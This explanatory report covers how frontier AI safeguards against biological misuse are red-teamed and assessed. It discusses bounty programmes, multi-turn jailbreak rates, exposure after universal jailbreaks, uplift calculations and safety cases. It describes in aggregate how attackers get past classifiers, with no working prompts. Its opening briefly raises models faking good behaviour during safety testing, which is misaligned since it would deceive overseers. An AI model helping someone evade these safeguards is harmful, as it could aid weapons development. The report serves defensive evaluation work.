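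The tested safeguards should be no stronger than those in the released product, and the model should behave the same way in both. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2025 that models could not reliably fake good behaviour during safety testing. A developer has to reassess that judgement for each more capable model.

Hours are also an unstable measure of effort, because an automated system like Anthropic's can now match the best human red teamers. The hours a red team spent in 2025 probably overstate what an attacker with comparable tools would need today.

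### Why partial answers matter less in a long project

A red teamer who gets six of ten requests answered has found a real weakness, but how useful it would be to an attacker depends on how many steps of his project have to succeed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's classifiers, offers a simple model. The attacker must complete all N steps of a project, and each step succeeds independently with the same probability p. His chance of finishing is then pᴺ.

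An attacker who must complete 20 steps, with a 90% chance of success at each, finishes about 12% of the time. With a 50% chance at each, he finishes about once in a million attempts. Safeguards that spoil many answers without blocking them all could therefore stop nearly every long project.

To apply the model to their own test, Sharma and colleagues assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time if the attacker gets as much detail as an unguarded model would give, 50% of the time with half the detail, and 5% of the time otherwise. They took their best red teamer's results to mean full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the other 40%, which gives an average success rate of 77% per step. They estimated that the safeguards reduced the attacker's chances of completing 50 steps about 100,000-fold.

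The same figures give a far smaller reduction for shorter projects. Over 20 steps, the attacker's chance of success falls roughly 67-fold, from 36% to about 0.5%. Over three steps, it falls only from 86% to 46%. These reductions all compare a guarded model with an unguarded one, so even a large reduction does not prove that the attacker could do just as much without the guarded model.

Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and its assumption that the steps are independent is especially doubtful. A jailbreak that works at one step often works at the next, and a person with good laboratory skills is good at many steps. If half of all attackers have a universal jailbreak and complete every step, while the other half fail every step, the average success rate at each step is still 50%. But half of the attackers finish all 20 steps, instead of the one in a million that independence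 would imply.

An attacker can also retry a failed step. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, allowing two attempts per step raises his chance of getting through a step to 75% and his chance of finishing 20 steps to 0.3%. With three attempts per step, he finishes about 7% of the time. Retrying helps him only if he notices that a step has failed and has the time and materials to repeat it. Many of the novices in Hong's trial were still using the wrong materials in their last attempt.

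Dependence between steps can also hurt the attacker, because an early mistake that he doesn't notice may ruin the later steps. The formula is therefore useful for showing why the number of steps matters, but a developer should not use its output as a risk estimate in a safety case.

### What Anthropic's bounty programmes found

Sharma and colleagues reported the first large test of these classifiers in early 2025. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to defeat a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively participated. Anthropic gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that the answers would not be dangerous in themselves. The company offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak and paid out $95,000. It estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on hours that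 participants reported themselves and may be too high.

None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine reports answered more than six questions in that much detail. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining all his reports. Results also varied widely by question. Over 30 reports answered the easiest one in at least half the detail, but only four answered the hardest.

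One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model. The classifier itself had worked, and Anthropic did not count the report as a universal jailbreak. That is fair for judging the classifier, but an attacker would still have benefited from the fault, so a developer that wants to know its risk has to test the complete system.

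The grading also had weaknesses. An AI system compared each answer with a list of points that unguarded answers usually contain, and long answers could gain marks without being very useful. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers were much less helpful than their scores suggest. On the other hand, participants could collect their money once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to seek better answers.

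The more serious limitation is that the red team attacked a system too strict to sell. Anthropic had set its classifiers so strictly that they would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. The company then built a more usable version to guard against chemical weapons misuse, which increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, this version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own refusals, but the human red team had not attacked it.

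When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that participants in another bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. This result was for its cybersecurity safeguards, so it is only indirect evidence about biology. Anthropic also said that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. A short test by specialists may therefore reveal more than a long one by a mixed crowd, and a count of hours is of little use unless the developer also reports who did the testing.

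A test can run for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak even if the rate of discovery is fairly high. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random, at an average of one every 330 hours, a 1,000-hour test would still find none about 5% of the time. A released model may attract 1,000 hours of effort very quickly.

### Cisco's tests

Cisco, which sells network and security products, published much less reassuring results in May 2026. For *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), the company's researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could respond to the model's replies. The success rate in these conversations ranged from 7.9% for an Amazon model to 88.3% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning mode on cut Grok's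 rate to 43.5%.

Results on single prompts predicted poorly how a model would do in a conversation. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7% of single prompts but in 24.7% of the longer attacks, and Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2%. Amazon's three models failed less often in the longer attacks than on single prompts. A developer that tests only single prompts could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

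The 88% figure is weak evidence about biological weapons. Conley and Chang covered a broad mixture of harms, including hate speech and profanity, and deliberately chose difficult prompts. They generally made about five attacks per model in each category, too few for a reliable figure on any one subject. They also tested the models themselves rather than finished products with content filters, so the results mainly show how well refusal training holds up. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) quotes Chang as saying that such added layers reduce the risk without eliminating it.

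Cisco's finding on biology became public in July. Digital Trends reported that Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained potentially dangerous answers, but it gave no success rate. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) covered the same story under a headline that put success rates as high as 88%. That number appears to come from the May report, but readers could easily mistake it for the share of biological weapons questions that chatbots answer.

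### Broken in five turns, yet no universal jailbreak

A tester can break a model within five turns even though a large bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, because the two results measure different things. The tester needs only one potentially dangerous answer, while a universal jailbreak has to produce detailed answers to nearly every question in a set. Anthropic's programme of early 2025 would have supported both conclusions, since dozens of reports contained an answer to the easiest question but none contained answers to all ten.

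The number of turns also leaves out most of the work, because it covers only the conversation that succeeded. The attacker may have had many failed conversations before it, or spent days preparing. To place Cisco's July result on an evasion-cost curve, one would need to know how many hours the researchers spent, how many questions they got answered and how the answers compared with those of an unguarded model.

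Both results matter. A developer may respond to a report like Cisco's by pointing out that nobody has found a universal jailbreak. That addresses the concern about a novice with a long project, but not the concern about a would-be bomber or a trained biologist who needs only one answer.

### Making results comparable

These tests differ in their questions, their grading, the skill of their red teams and the safeguards in place, so nobody can use them to rank the companies. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from a research organisation that works on AI policy, makes seven recommendations for developers:

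1. Report how the safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, for each category of biological risk, and how often they block harmless prompts.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Report separately on each major way of offering the model, since the safeguards may differ between platforms and groups of customers.
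4. State how the safeguards will become stronger as the model's biological uplift grows within one capability rating.
5. Report how new findings lead the developer to reassess and update the safeguards.
6. Give vetted researchers access to capabilities that the public cannot use.
7. Where this access comes with weaker restrictions on the model, make up for them with additional oversight.

The second recommendation would do most to settle disputes like the one over Cisco's results, especially if developers reported both the hours per fulfilled request and the quality of the answers. The third addresses failures like the gap on the platforms Anthropic's contractors used, which testing the public product could not have revealed.

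A drawback of shared benchmarks is that companies will train their safeguards on any questions they can see. Clymer and colleagues instead want to hide the requests from the people who build the safeguards. An outside body could hold the questions and run the tests itself, but it would need access to every company's system and would have to keep replacing questions that leaked.

GovAI notes that current tests concentrate on model-level safeguards and neglect others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine them all into "safeguard levels", each adequate against certain kinds of attacker. Levels would be easier to compare than curves, but they could hide important differences, such as when one product gives occasional answers to many people and another with the same level gives everything to the few who find a universal jailbreak.

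## How exposure changes over months of deployment

Even a large red team makes far fewer attempts to jailbreak a model than the public does after release. A flaw too rare to appear in testing may therefore appear later. The harm it can do then depends on who finds it and how soon the developer learns of it.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt to get past the safeguards succeeds with the same chance q, however the earlier attempts went. All of n attempts fail with chance (1 − q)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with chance 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in 100 million, the chances are:

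| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% |
| 10 million | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 63% |
| 1 billion | 99.995% |

A developer that made a million test attempts would very probably miss the flaw, but a billion attempts after release would almost certainly expose it.

It is hard to choose n. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day, but very few of those are attempts to get help with a weapon. If 1,000 people each tried 20 wordings a day against the biology safeguards, they would make 7.3 million attempts in a year and have about a 7% chance of hitting this flaw. A program sending ten requests a second could make as many attempts in nine days if nobody banned the account. The developer should base n on how many people are trying, and with what tools, rather than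 on its total traffic.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is false partly because they all run against the same safeguards. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its classifier has a flaw that one attempt in a million exploits, and a 99% chance that no attempt can succeed. The average chance per attempt is still one in 100 million, but the chance that any of a billion attempts succeeds is only 1%. The near-certainty in the table holds only if the developer knows that the flaw exists.

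Attackers also learn, which makes the formula err in the other direction. An attacker can see which wordings come close and adjust them, so his hundredth attempt may be much better than his first. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes Anthropic's work with the American and British government testing bodies. It reports that outside teams that kept working on Anthropic's system found more complex vulnerabilities as their expertise grew. These teams had advantages that an attacker lacks, including direct access to the classifiers' scores.

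Successes also come in bursts, because once somebody has a working jailbreak, anyone they share it with can succeed on the first attempt until a repair stops it from working for everyone. The formula is a good reason to distrust a clean test result, but it cannot be used to forecast what will happen after release.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Jones and colleagues found a way to get some information about how close attempts came to succeeding, even from a test in which they all failed. A model can answer the same text differently each time, so a query that it refuses 999 times may work on the thousandth. They call the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability, and they measure it even for queries that look harmless.

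If people send n different queries once each, with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that all attempts are equally likely to work. If 999 queries each work one time in a million and one query works one time in five, the chance that at least one works is about 20%, and nearly all of that comes from the one query. An average over all the queries would hide this, so the task is to forecast the highest success rate of any query in a much larger set.

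Jones and colleagues found that the worst queries get worse in a regular way. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. They found that −log Q(n) shrinks roughly as a power of n. In other words, if Q(n) is written as one in 10ˣ, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies x by about the same fraction. An invented example shows how quickly this can matter:

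| Number of queries | x | How often the worst query works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

The developer measures the first two rows and extrapolates the rest by multiplying x by three quarters each time. Its test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no dangerous answer. But an attacker who found the worst of a million queries and sent it 1,000 times would have about a 95% chance of getting one. The actual method fits a line through the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, so a few unusual queries can shift the forecast considerably.

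To check the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used two 2024 Claude models and their base versions, and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 from a sample of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were that close. But the average error across all settings was about a factor of 50, so some misses were very large.

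Underestimates are the dangerous errors here because they make a developer feel safe. The method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on the worst.

The forecasting method's main weakness is the attacker it assumes. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and no attacker in their experiment learned from failure. They also mostly measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but only a rough sign of useful instructions. Real attackers will probably do better than the simulated ones, so a developer can take an alarming forecast seriously, but a reassuring forecast is much weaker evidence.

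### What happens after someone finds a jailbreak

A person who finds a universal jailbreak can keep it, share it with a few others, sell it, post it publicly or report it for a reward. If they keep it, only they can use it, but the developer may not learn of it for months. If they post it, far more people can use it, but the developer can also find it by searching the web.

Anyone selling a jailbreak has to trust the buyers, because any of them could report it and collect the reward. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) put the top reward at $26,000. If a skilled tester needs about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak, that comes to $520 an hour. By February 2026 Anthropic had raised the maximum to $45,000. It also pays outside firms to look for jailbreaks and stolen access keys on criminal markets, partly to learn whether jailbreaks sell for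 more than the company would pay, which would give finders a reason not to report them.

Once the developer knows of a jailbreak, how long it takes to fix depends on the kind of weakness it exploits. In 2025 Anthropic expected to deal with many jailbreaks in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but thought an attack that revealed a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to fix. After the fix, the jailbreak may come back in altered form, or work again on the next model or a cheaper version of the classifier.

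A repair can protect against some of these later versions. Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-team exercise into an older and a newer half, and trained a classifier on AI-written variations of the older ones. The success rate of the newer attacks, which the classifier had not seen, fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, the people who wrote those attacks had never faced the retrained classifier, so they had no reason to work around it. A real attacker would notice that a jailbreak had stopped working and change it.

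Davies's team at AISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find universal jailbreaks and get them fixed. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he says that attacks have become more sophisticated as defences have improved. A fix therefore removes the easiest version of an attack first, and may leave a harder version for someone with more skill.

### How much of the year the model is exposed

Exposed time is the share of a period in which at least one universal jailbreak works. If four universal jailbreaks appear in a year and each works for ten days, with no overlap, the model is exposed for 40 days, or 11% of the year. If they appear at random, some may overlap, so the exposed share will be a little smaller on average.

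The last column of the table gives the chance that an attacker with a six-month project could use at least one of the jailbreaks at some point, again assuming that they appear at random and that the attacker learns of each one immediately.

| Days each jailbreak stays open | Exposed share, no overlap | Exposed share, random timing | Chance of some access in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 87% |
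| 10 | 11% | 10% | 88% |
| 60 | 66% | 48% | 93% |

Repairing each jailbreak in two days instead of sixty greatly reduces the time the model is exposed, but barely changes the chance that the attacker gets some help during the project. To reduce that chance, the developer has to make universal jailbreaks rarer. With one a year instead of four, and ten days to repair it, the chance would fall to about 41%.

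Fixing jailbreaks faster helps most against an attacker who needs the model throughout a project, because one who needs only a few answers can save up questions and wait for the next jailbreak.

The days in the table run from when a jailbreak starts to work. If someone uses a jailbreak secretly for 90 days before the developer learns of it, and the developer fixes it five days later, that person has had 95 days of access. A developer that counted only the last five days would greatly underestimate the exposure.

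In 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 36 to 73 days a year. Nine months later, the company had not learned of any such public jailbreaks, a better result than it had forecast. However, jailbreaks that testers had reported privately took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped. The company gave no figure for the delay, so an outsider cannot include these jailbreaks in a table like the one above.

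Failures of the system around a model also add to the time it is exposed. Anthropic wrote in both reports that it would treat an outage of its output classifiers as similar to the availability of a universal jailbreak, although worse, and that it expected such outages to be rare. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's contractors' platforms had no biological classifiers for eleven months. By Anthropic's standard, that was a long exposure, even though the public never had this access.

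In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, Zvi (2026) concluded from this that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had used a route where the classifiers weren't running. A count of jailbreaks alone would miss such cases.

### Why Anthropic puts public jailbreaks first

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic judged that the most likely way for an attacker to get months of help from a guarded model is to use a highly effective universal jailbreak found through an ordinary web search. This requires no skill or contacts, and it works against most models without classifiers. If safeguards block this route, the attacker has to discover a jailbreak himself, buy one, misuse a vetted customer's access or steal the model's files, all of which Anthropic considers less likely.

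Anthropic's main evidence is that it learned of no public universal jailbreak against its upgraded classifiers between their launch in May 2025 and February 2026. Investigators it hired also found none in private forums, but Anthropic said it was hard to tell whether none existed or the investigators had failed to get into the right places. The evidence about private jailbreaks is therefore weak, but the evidence about public ones is fairly strong, because Anthropic can also find any jailbreak that a novice can find by searching.

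The company relies on its testers for evidence about private discovery of jailbreaks. More than 100 people a month had taken part in its bounty programme since May 2025, and they and other red teams had found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks. Most of these appeared to make the model's answers considerably worse, though the company had done only limited testing. In 2025 Anthropic added that an attacker would have to find a private jailbreak well before all the bounty hunters, other red teams and people who post jailbreaks publicly, or a fix would soon end the attacker's access.

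An attacker who wants to buy a jailbreak also depends on the seller to find one that nobody reports, offer it only to buyers who keep quiet, and happen to include the attacker among them. Buying is also risky, since investigators may be watching the market. Anthropic judged this combination unlikely.

Its August report weakens the argument about testers. When Zvi read it, he was struck that AISI seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels, and he doubted that AISI was anywhere near the limit of what is possible. If a small team of specialists finds jailbreaks that a hundred bounty hunters miss, a skilled attacker might also find one that the bounty hunters would take a long time to discover. AISI's record may overstate this danger, because Anthropic has given government testers information that attackers don't have.

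Zvi also objects to the weight Anthropic gives to months of continuous help. An attacker may be stuck on only a few problems, and one good conversation might solve them. A narrow jailbreak would then be enough. Anthropic acknowledges that it is less confident in its safeguards in this case.

Anthropic's ranking is a sensible guide to what to fix first, because a public jailbreak helps every would-be attacker at once. It is less useful for estimating the remaining risk, because the few people who can find or buy a private jailbreak may include the most capable attackers.

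### The ten-hour objection

Critics of this ranking argue that a serious group does not need a public jailbreak because it can make its own. One critic estimated that this takes roughly ten hours for almost any model. That is about 1% of the 1,040 hours in six months of full-time work, so it would probably not deter someone willing to spend that long on a biological weapon.

Defenders of the classifiers reply that the ten-hour figure comes from the wrong kind of test. The disputed example concerned a chemical weapon, and Anthropic's strongest protection at the time covered only biology. Testers who later got past the biology filters reported spending about 40 person-hours developing a general method, and Anthropic then fixed the weakness it exploited.

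A public challenge in Anthropic's 2025 report gives a similar figure. Of the 339 people who got past an early version of its classifiers on the first of eight chemical weapons questions, only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. That average is a rough guide at best, because it comes from only four people and Anthropic later released different classifiers.

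Even 50 hours would be only about 5% of the six-month project. On cost alone, then, the objection survives the correction. Whether the safeguards still matter depends on how often the attacker has to pay that cost:

| What the attacker has to do | Hours | Share of a six-month project |
|---|---|---|
| Find one universal jailbreak, which nobody repairs | 50 | 5% |
| Find a new universal jailbreak every 20 days | 450 | 43% |
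| Spend ten hours on each of 50 answers | 500 | 48% |

The first row shows the critics' case. In the second, the developer keeps finding and fixing the attacker's jailbreaks, so the attacker needs nine of them. The third applies if the attacker can make only narrow jailbreaks. A group could easily spare the time needed in the first case, but either of the others would take nearly half its time. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the developer would notice someone using a private jailbreak.

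The search may reveal the attacker if the developer is looking, because he has to send many suspicious requests before he finds a method that works. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it had given less priority to reviewing conversations after they took place, because the results had not been actionable enough. In June it introduced automatic assessments of conversations, which should make the second row more likely.

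An attacker also lacks the automatic grader that checked the testers' answers in the challenge. The testers needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback to pass the sixth question, and those who had answered seven questions worked for at least three more hours on the eighth. Without a grader, a trained biologist would be much better able than a novice to judge the answers.

The hours could also fall for a group that has an automated system for finding jailbreaks or recruits someone who can make them. So the objection is most convincing for a group with some skill in both biology and jailbreaking, and least convincing for the lone novice Anthropic's argument focuses on.

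### What lowers exposure over time

Classifiers have become harder to defeat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 advanced models. According to a summary by MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, AISI's testers could still jailbreak every model, but it took them 40 times longer than before. That could still be a small obstacle. If a jailbreak once took 15 minutes, it would now take ten hours, which is the figure in the critics' objection.

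The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that by January 2026, testing of Anthropic's method had, for the first time, found no universal jailbreaks. This is an improvement on the previous year's challenge, but a test that finds no jailbreaks only limits how common the remaining flaws can be.

Bans reduce exposure by slowing the search for a jailbreak, so they work best against attackers who are still searching. Once attackers have a jailbreak that triggers no alarm, a developer that relies on alarms has no grounds to ban them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, but it cannot include anyone the company failed to notice.

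The number of easy flaws should also fall as people find them and the developer repairs them. Suppose a model has 20 flaws and people discover a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. They find two in the first month. If the developer repairs every flaw soon after its discovery, between five and six remain after a year, and people find about one every two months. The decline could be faster, because Anthropic has found that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one repair may remove several. It could also slow down sooner, because people find the easy flaws first, leaving only the difficult ones.

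This decline happens only if the system stays the same. If product changes add two new flaws a month, the stock in the example stays at 20 even though the developer keeps making repairs. A new model, a cheaper classifier or a new way of offering the model can introduce such flaws. Anthropic says it generally runs a separate bounty programme before significantly changing its classifiers, which should catch some of these flaws before release. A developer that replaces its main model every few months may never reach the quiet period that a year of repairs would otherwise bring.

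## Calculating yearly risk and the time left to respond

Red teams measure their results in hours of effort, but deciding whether to release an AI model requires an estimate of harm. Clymer and colleagues connect the two with an "uplift model", a short calculation of how much more harm would occur each year with the safeguarded model available than without the model. The developer compares the result with a limit it has set beforehand. It can also use the calculation to estimate how fast risk would rise if the safeguards suddenly failed, and therefore how quickly it would have to respond.

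### From evasion cost to yearly risk

The calculation deals with one route to mass harm at a time. An attempt is a project on which a novice, here someone working alone with less than $30,000, spends more than two weeks. Experts on the threat estimate four quantities:

- a, the expected number of attempts in a year
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt, for instance in deaths
- f(t), the distribution of the time attackers invest, since some give up after three weeks and others carry on for a year
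- n(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work with no AI model

The experts also use tests of the AI model's capabilities to estimate u(t), the chance of success after t days with an unguarded model, and Q, the number of requests an attacker makes per day. E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards, comes from the red team's results.

The yearly risk without the AI model is then

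R(none) = a × D × ∫ n(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across attackers who invest different amounts of time. Putting u(t) in place of n(t) gives the risk from an unguarded model. The guarded model has its own success curve, g(t), which the developer finds by shifting the unguarded curve:

g(r/Q + E(r)) = u(r/Q)

An attacker with the unguarded model needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, he needs E(r) more days to get the same answers and the same chance of success. If 40 requests take 40 days and evading the safeguards takes another 25, his chance of success on day 65 is what it would otherwise have been on day 40. Putting g(t) into the integral gives R(guarded), and the uplift is R(guarded) − R(none).

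The paper's formula for the risk without an AI model contains a misprint. It uses the unguarded curve, u(t), but the definitions call for n(t), which appears in none of the equations. Anyone who used the printed formula would subtract the unguarded risk from the guarded risk, so even very weak safeguards would make the AI model appear to prevent attacks.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented. Attackers make ten attempts a year, each lasting 138 days on average. Each day of work raises the chance of success by 0.000002 without the AI model and by 0.00001 with an unguarded model. Attackers make one request a day, and evading the safeguards takes one extra day per request. A day's progress with the guarded model therefore takes two days, so the chance of success grows by 0.000005 a day.

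Without the AI model, the expected number of successes in a year is 10 × 138 × 0.000002, or 0.00276. The other rows use the same calculation.

| Situation | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.00276 | |
| Unguarded model | 0.0138 | 0.01104 |
| 1 day of evasion per request | 0.0069 | 0.00414 |
| 2 days per request | 0.0046 | 0.00184 |
| 4 days per request | 0.00276 | 0 |
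| 9 days per request | 0.00138 | −0.00138 |

Safeguards that add one day to each request halve the attackers' speed and remove more than 60% of the uplift. If each successful attack killed 100,000 people, the model would still add 414 expected deaths a year with these safeguards, compared with 1,104 without them. These are averages over many possible years, nearly all of which would have no successful attack.

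The negative result in the last row cannot be right, because the formula assumes that an attacker keeps using the AI model even when it slows him down. At four days per request, working with the model takes as long as working without it, and at longer delays he would do better to stop using it. A developer should therefore read any negative result as zero, not as evidence that its product makes people safer.

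The average evasion time can also be misleading. Suppose half the attackers have a universal jailbreak that adds no time, while the other half need two days per request. The average is still one day, but the uplift rises by more than half, from 0.00414 to 0.00644. The developer therefore has to calculate the risk for each red teamer's curve before averaging, rather than average the hours first.

A lasting universal jailbreak removes nearly all the benefit of the safeguards. If every attacker spent 50 hours finding one that nobody patched, each would start about six working days late. The uplift would then be 0.01044, about 95% of the figure without safeguards.

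The inputs to this calculation are hard to obtain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends asking experts separately for the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, so that they don't have to guess the total directly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points to work by Righetti, who combined historical studies, expert judgement and forecasts to estimate the risk of bioterrorism. The history of attacks is too short to determine the inputs on its own. Ten attempts a year with a 0.0276% chance each would produce the same expected total as one attempt a year with a 0.276% chance.

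### When the safeguards suddenly fail

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak appears and completely defeats the safeguards. The simulation starts misuse attempts at random times and, over many runs, records how the frequency of successful attempts changes after the jailbreak.

Attackers keep the progress they have made when a model is jailbroken. In the worked example, a person who has spent 60 days with the guarded model has a 0.0003 chance of success, the same as someone who has spent 30 days with an unguarded model. If the jailbreak happens then, he continues at the unguarded speed. Ten days later his chance is 0.0004, compared with 0.00035 if the safeguards had held.

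In the researchers' example, risk crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears. They allow the developer one month to respond, which seems to leave ample time. The three months depend on the inputs they chose, especially the shape of the success curve and how far attackers have got when the safeguards fail.

In the worked example, each attempt's chance of success grows linearly. About 3.8 attempts are in progress on an average day, and each one's chance of success grows by 0.000005 a day before the jailbreak and 0.00001 a day afterwards. The yearly risk, measured as the rate at which attackers gain chances of success, therefore rises from 0.0069 to 0.0138 on the day of the jailbreak.

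The simulation instead counts a success on the day an attempt ends. This is also valid, but it shows the rise in risk from the same jailbreak later and more gradually. If every attempt lasts exactly 138 days, one that ends a day after the jailbreak has had only one day of better help. The yearly figure therefore rises by 0.00005 a day and takes 138 days to reach 0.0138.

The simulation code printed in the paper has its own error: it adds the progress an attacker made before the jailbreak twice. In the worked example, that error alone would raise the figure to 0.0138 on the first day, even when the figure counts only finished attempts. If the program that produced the three-month result had the same error, it would have overstated the risk after the jailbreak, and the true delay would be longer.

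A delay is easier to defend if attackers need many answers before they have any chance of success. Suppose, again as an invented case, that an attempt cannot succeed until the attacker has 100 answers, and that every attacker gives up after 138 days. The guarded model then adds no successes until the jailbreak appears.

| Evasion cost per request | Answers after 138 days with safeguards | First possible success after the jailbreak |
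|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 92 | Day 24 |
| 1 day | 69 | Day 62 |
| 4 days | 28 | Day 91 |

Better safeguards therefore give the developer more time to respond after they fail, because attackers are further from their goal at that point. With the weakest safeguards in the table, a response that took a month would come too late.

The table also holds only if everyone stops after 138 days. An attacker who had worked for 190 days against the one-day safeguards would already have 95 answers and need only five more days. The average attempt is therefore a poor guide to how soon the first success could come.

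The simulation makes three assumptions of its own. First, it treats the jailbroken model as equivalent to an unguarded one, which probably overstates the risk, since many jailbreaks make answers worse. Second, it assumes that the jailbreak attracts no new attackers. Third, it assumes that any two attackers with the same chance of success today will progress at the same speed from now on. This is doubtful when one of them has been stuck on a single problem for weeks, because one good answer might move that person forward much faster than the curve shows.

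### How long the developer can take

The allowed response time is the gap between the current uplift and the limit, divided by the daily rise in uplift after a failure. In the worked example, the uplift is 0.00414 and rises by 0.00005 a day if one counts finished attempts. With a limit of 0.007, the developer has about 57 days to respond. With a limit of 0.005, the developer has about 17 days, so a one-month response is too slow even though the model is under the limit at release.

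A developer in the second position could improve its safeguards, learn to respond faster, or restrict access from the start. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release. They say their figure of one month is an arbitrary stand-in for whatever period a developer can honestly promise.

Risk takes time to return to its old level after a repair. If the developer in the worked example repairs the jailbreak after 30 days, the yearly figure for finished attempts will have climbed from 0.0069 to 0.0084 by then. It stays there until day 138, as people who had 30 days of better help complete their projects, and returns to 0.0069 on day 168. If the developer waited until the figure reached the limit before acting, it would therefore stay at the limit for months.

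If risk rises linearly with the number of days on which a universal jailbreak works, a yearly limit on those days is a more useful guide than a deadline. Each one adds about 0.000019 expected successes, whenever it falls. A developer that wanted to keep the total uplift for the year under 0.005 could allow about 45 such days, in one long lapse or several short ones.

The three months in the simulation begin when the jailbreak appears, but the month in the developer's promise begins only when it identifies the rising risk. If the jailbreak were used unnoticed for 70 days, a response that took the full month would come too late. Anthropic made a similar promise in its May 2025 report, which said that its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, would investigate and correct any meaningful weakening of the safeguards within 30 days of the company learning about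 it.

### The safety case, claim by claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) also ask the developer to list "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might fail to support a claim.

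The top claim in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is that the AI model does not increase the risk of a given kind of harm beyond the limit. Eleven lowest-level claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The AI model can add serious risk only through the pathway studied | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
| The developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing risk rise towards the limit | Its written procedures |
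| The test requests match what attackers would ask | Experts' judgement |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than those in the product | The two differ only in how often retraining runs, which experts consider a cautious change |
| Red teamers are at least as skilled, equipped and motivated as novices | Their records, pay and access, and the ban on owning company shares |
| The AI model behaves the same in the test and in use | Arguments that tampering or faked good behaviour is unlikely |
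| The test does not overstate the cost of account bans | A second red team, with experts adjusting for illegal methods |
| The calculation does not understate current risk | Experts' judgement of the inputs and assumptions |
| The simulation does not understate how fast risk would rise | Experts' judgement of its assumptions |
| Risk forecast one month ahead is below the limit | The results of the calculation and simulation |
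| The safeguards stay in place throughout the deployment | Written procedures, and the view that no outsider is likely to remove them |

Several of these claims, including the two about the calculation and the simulation, depend mainly on what experts believe. This is hard to avoid for an event that has never happened, but it means that the rest of an argument can be guesswork even when its red-team results are precise.

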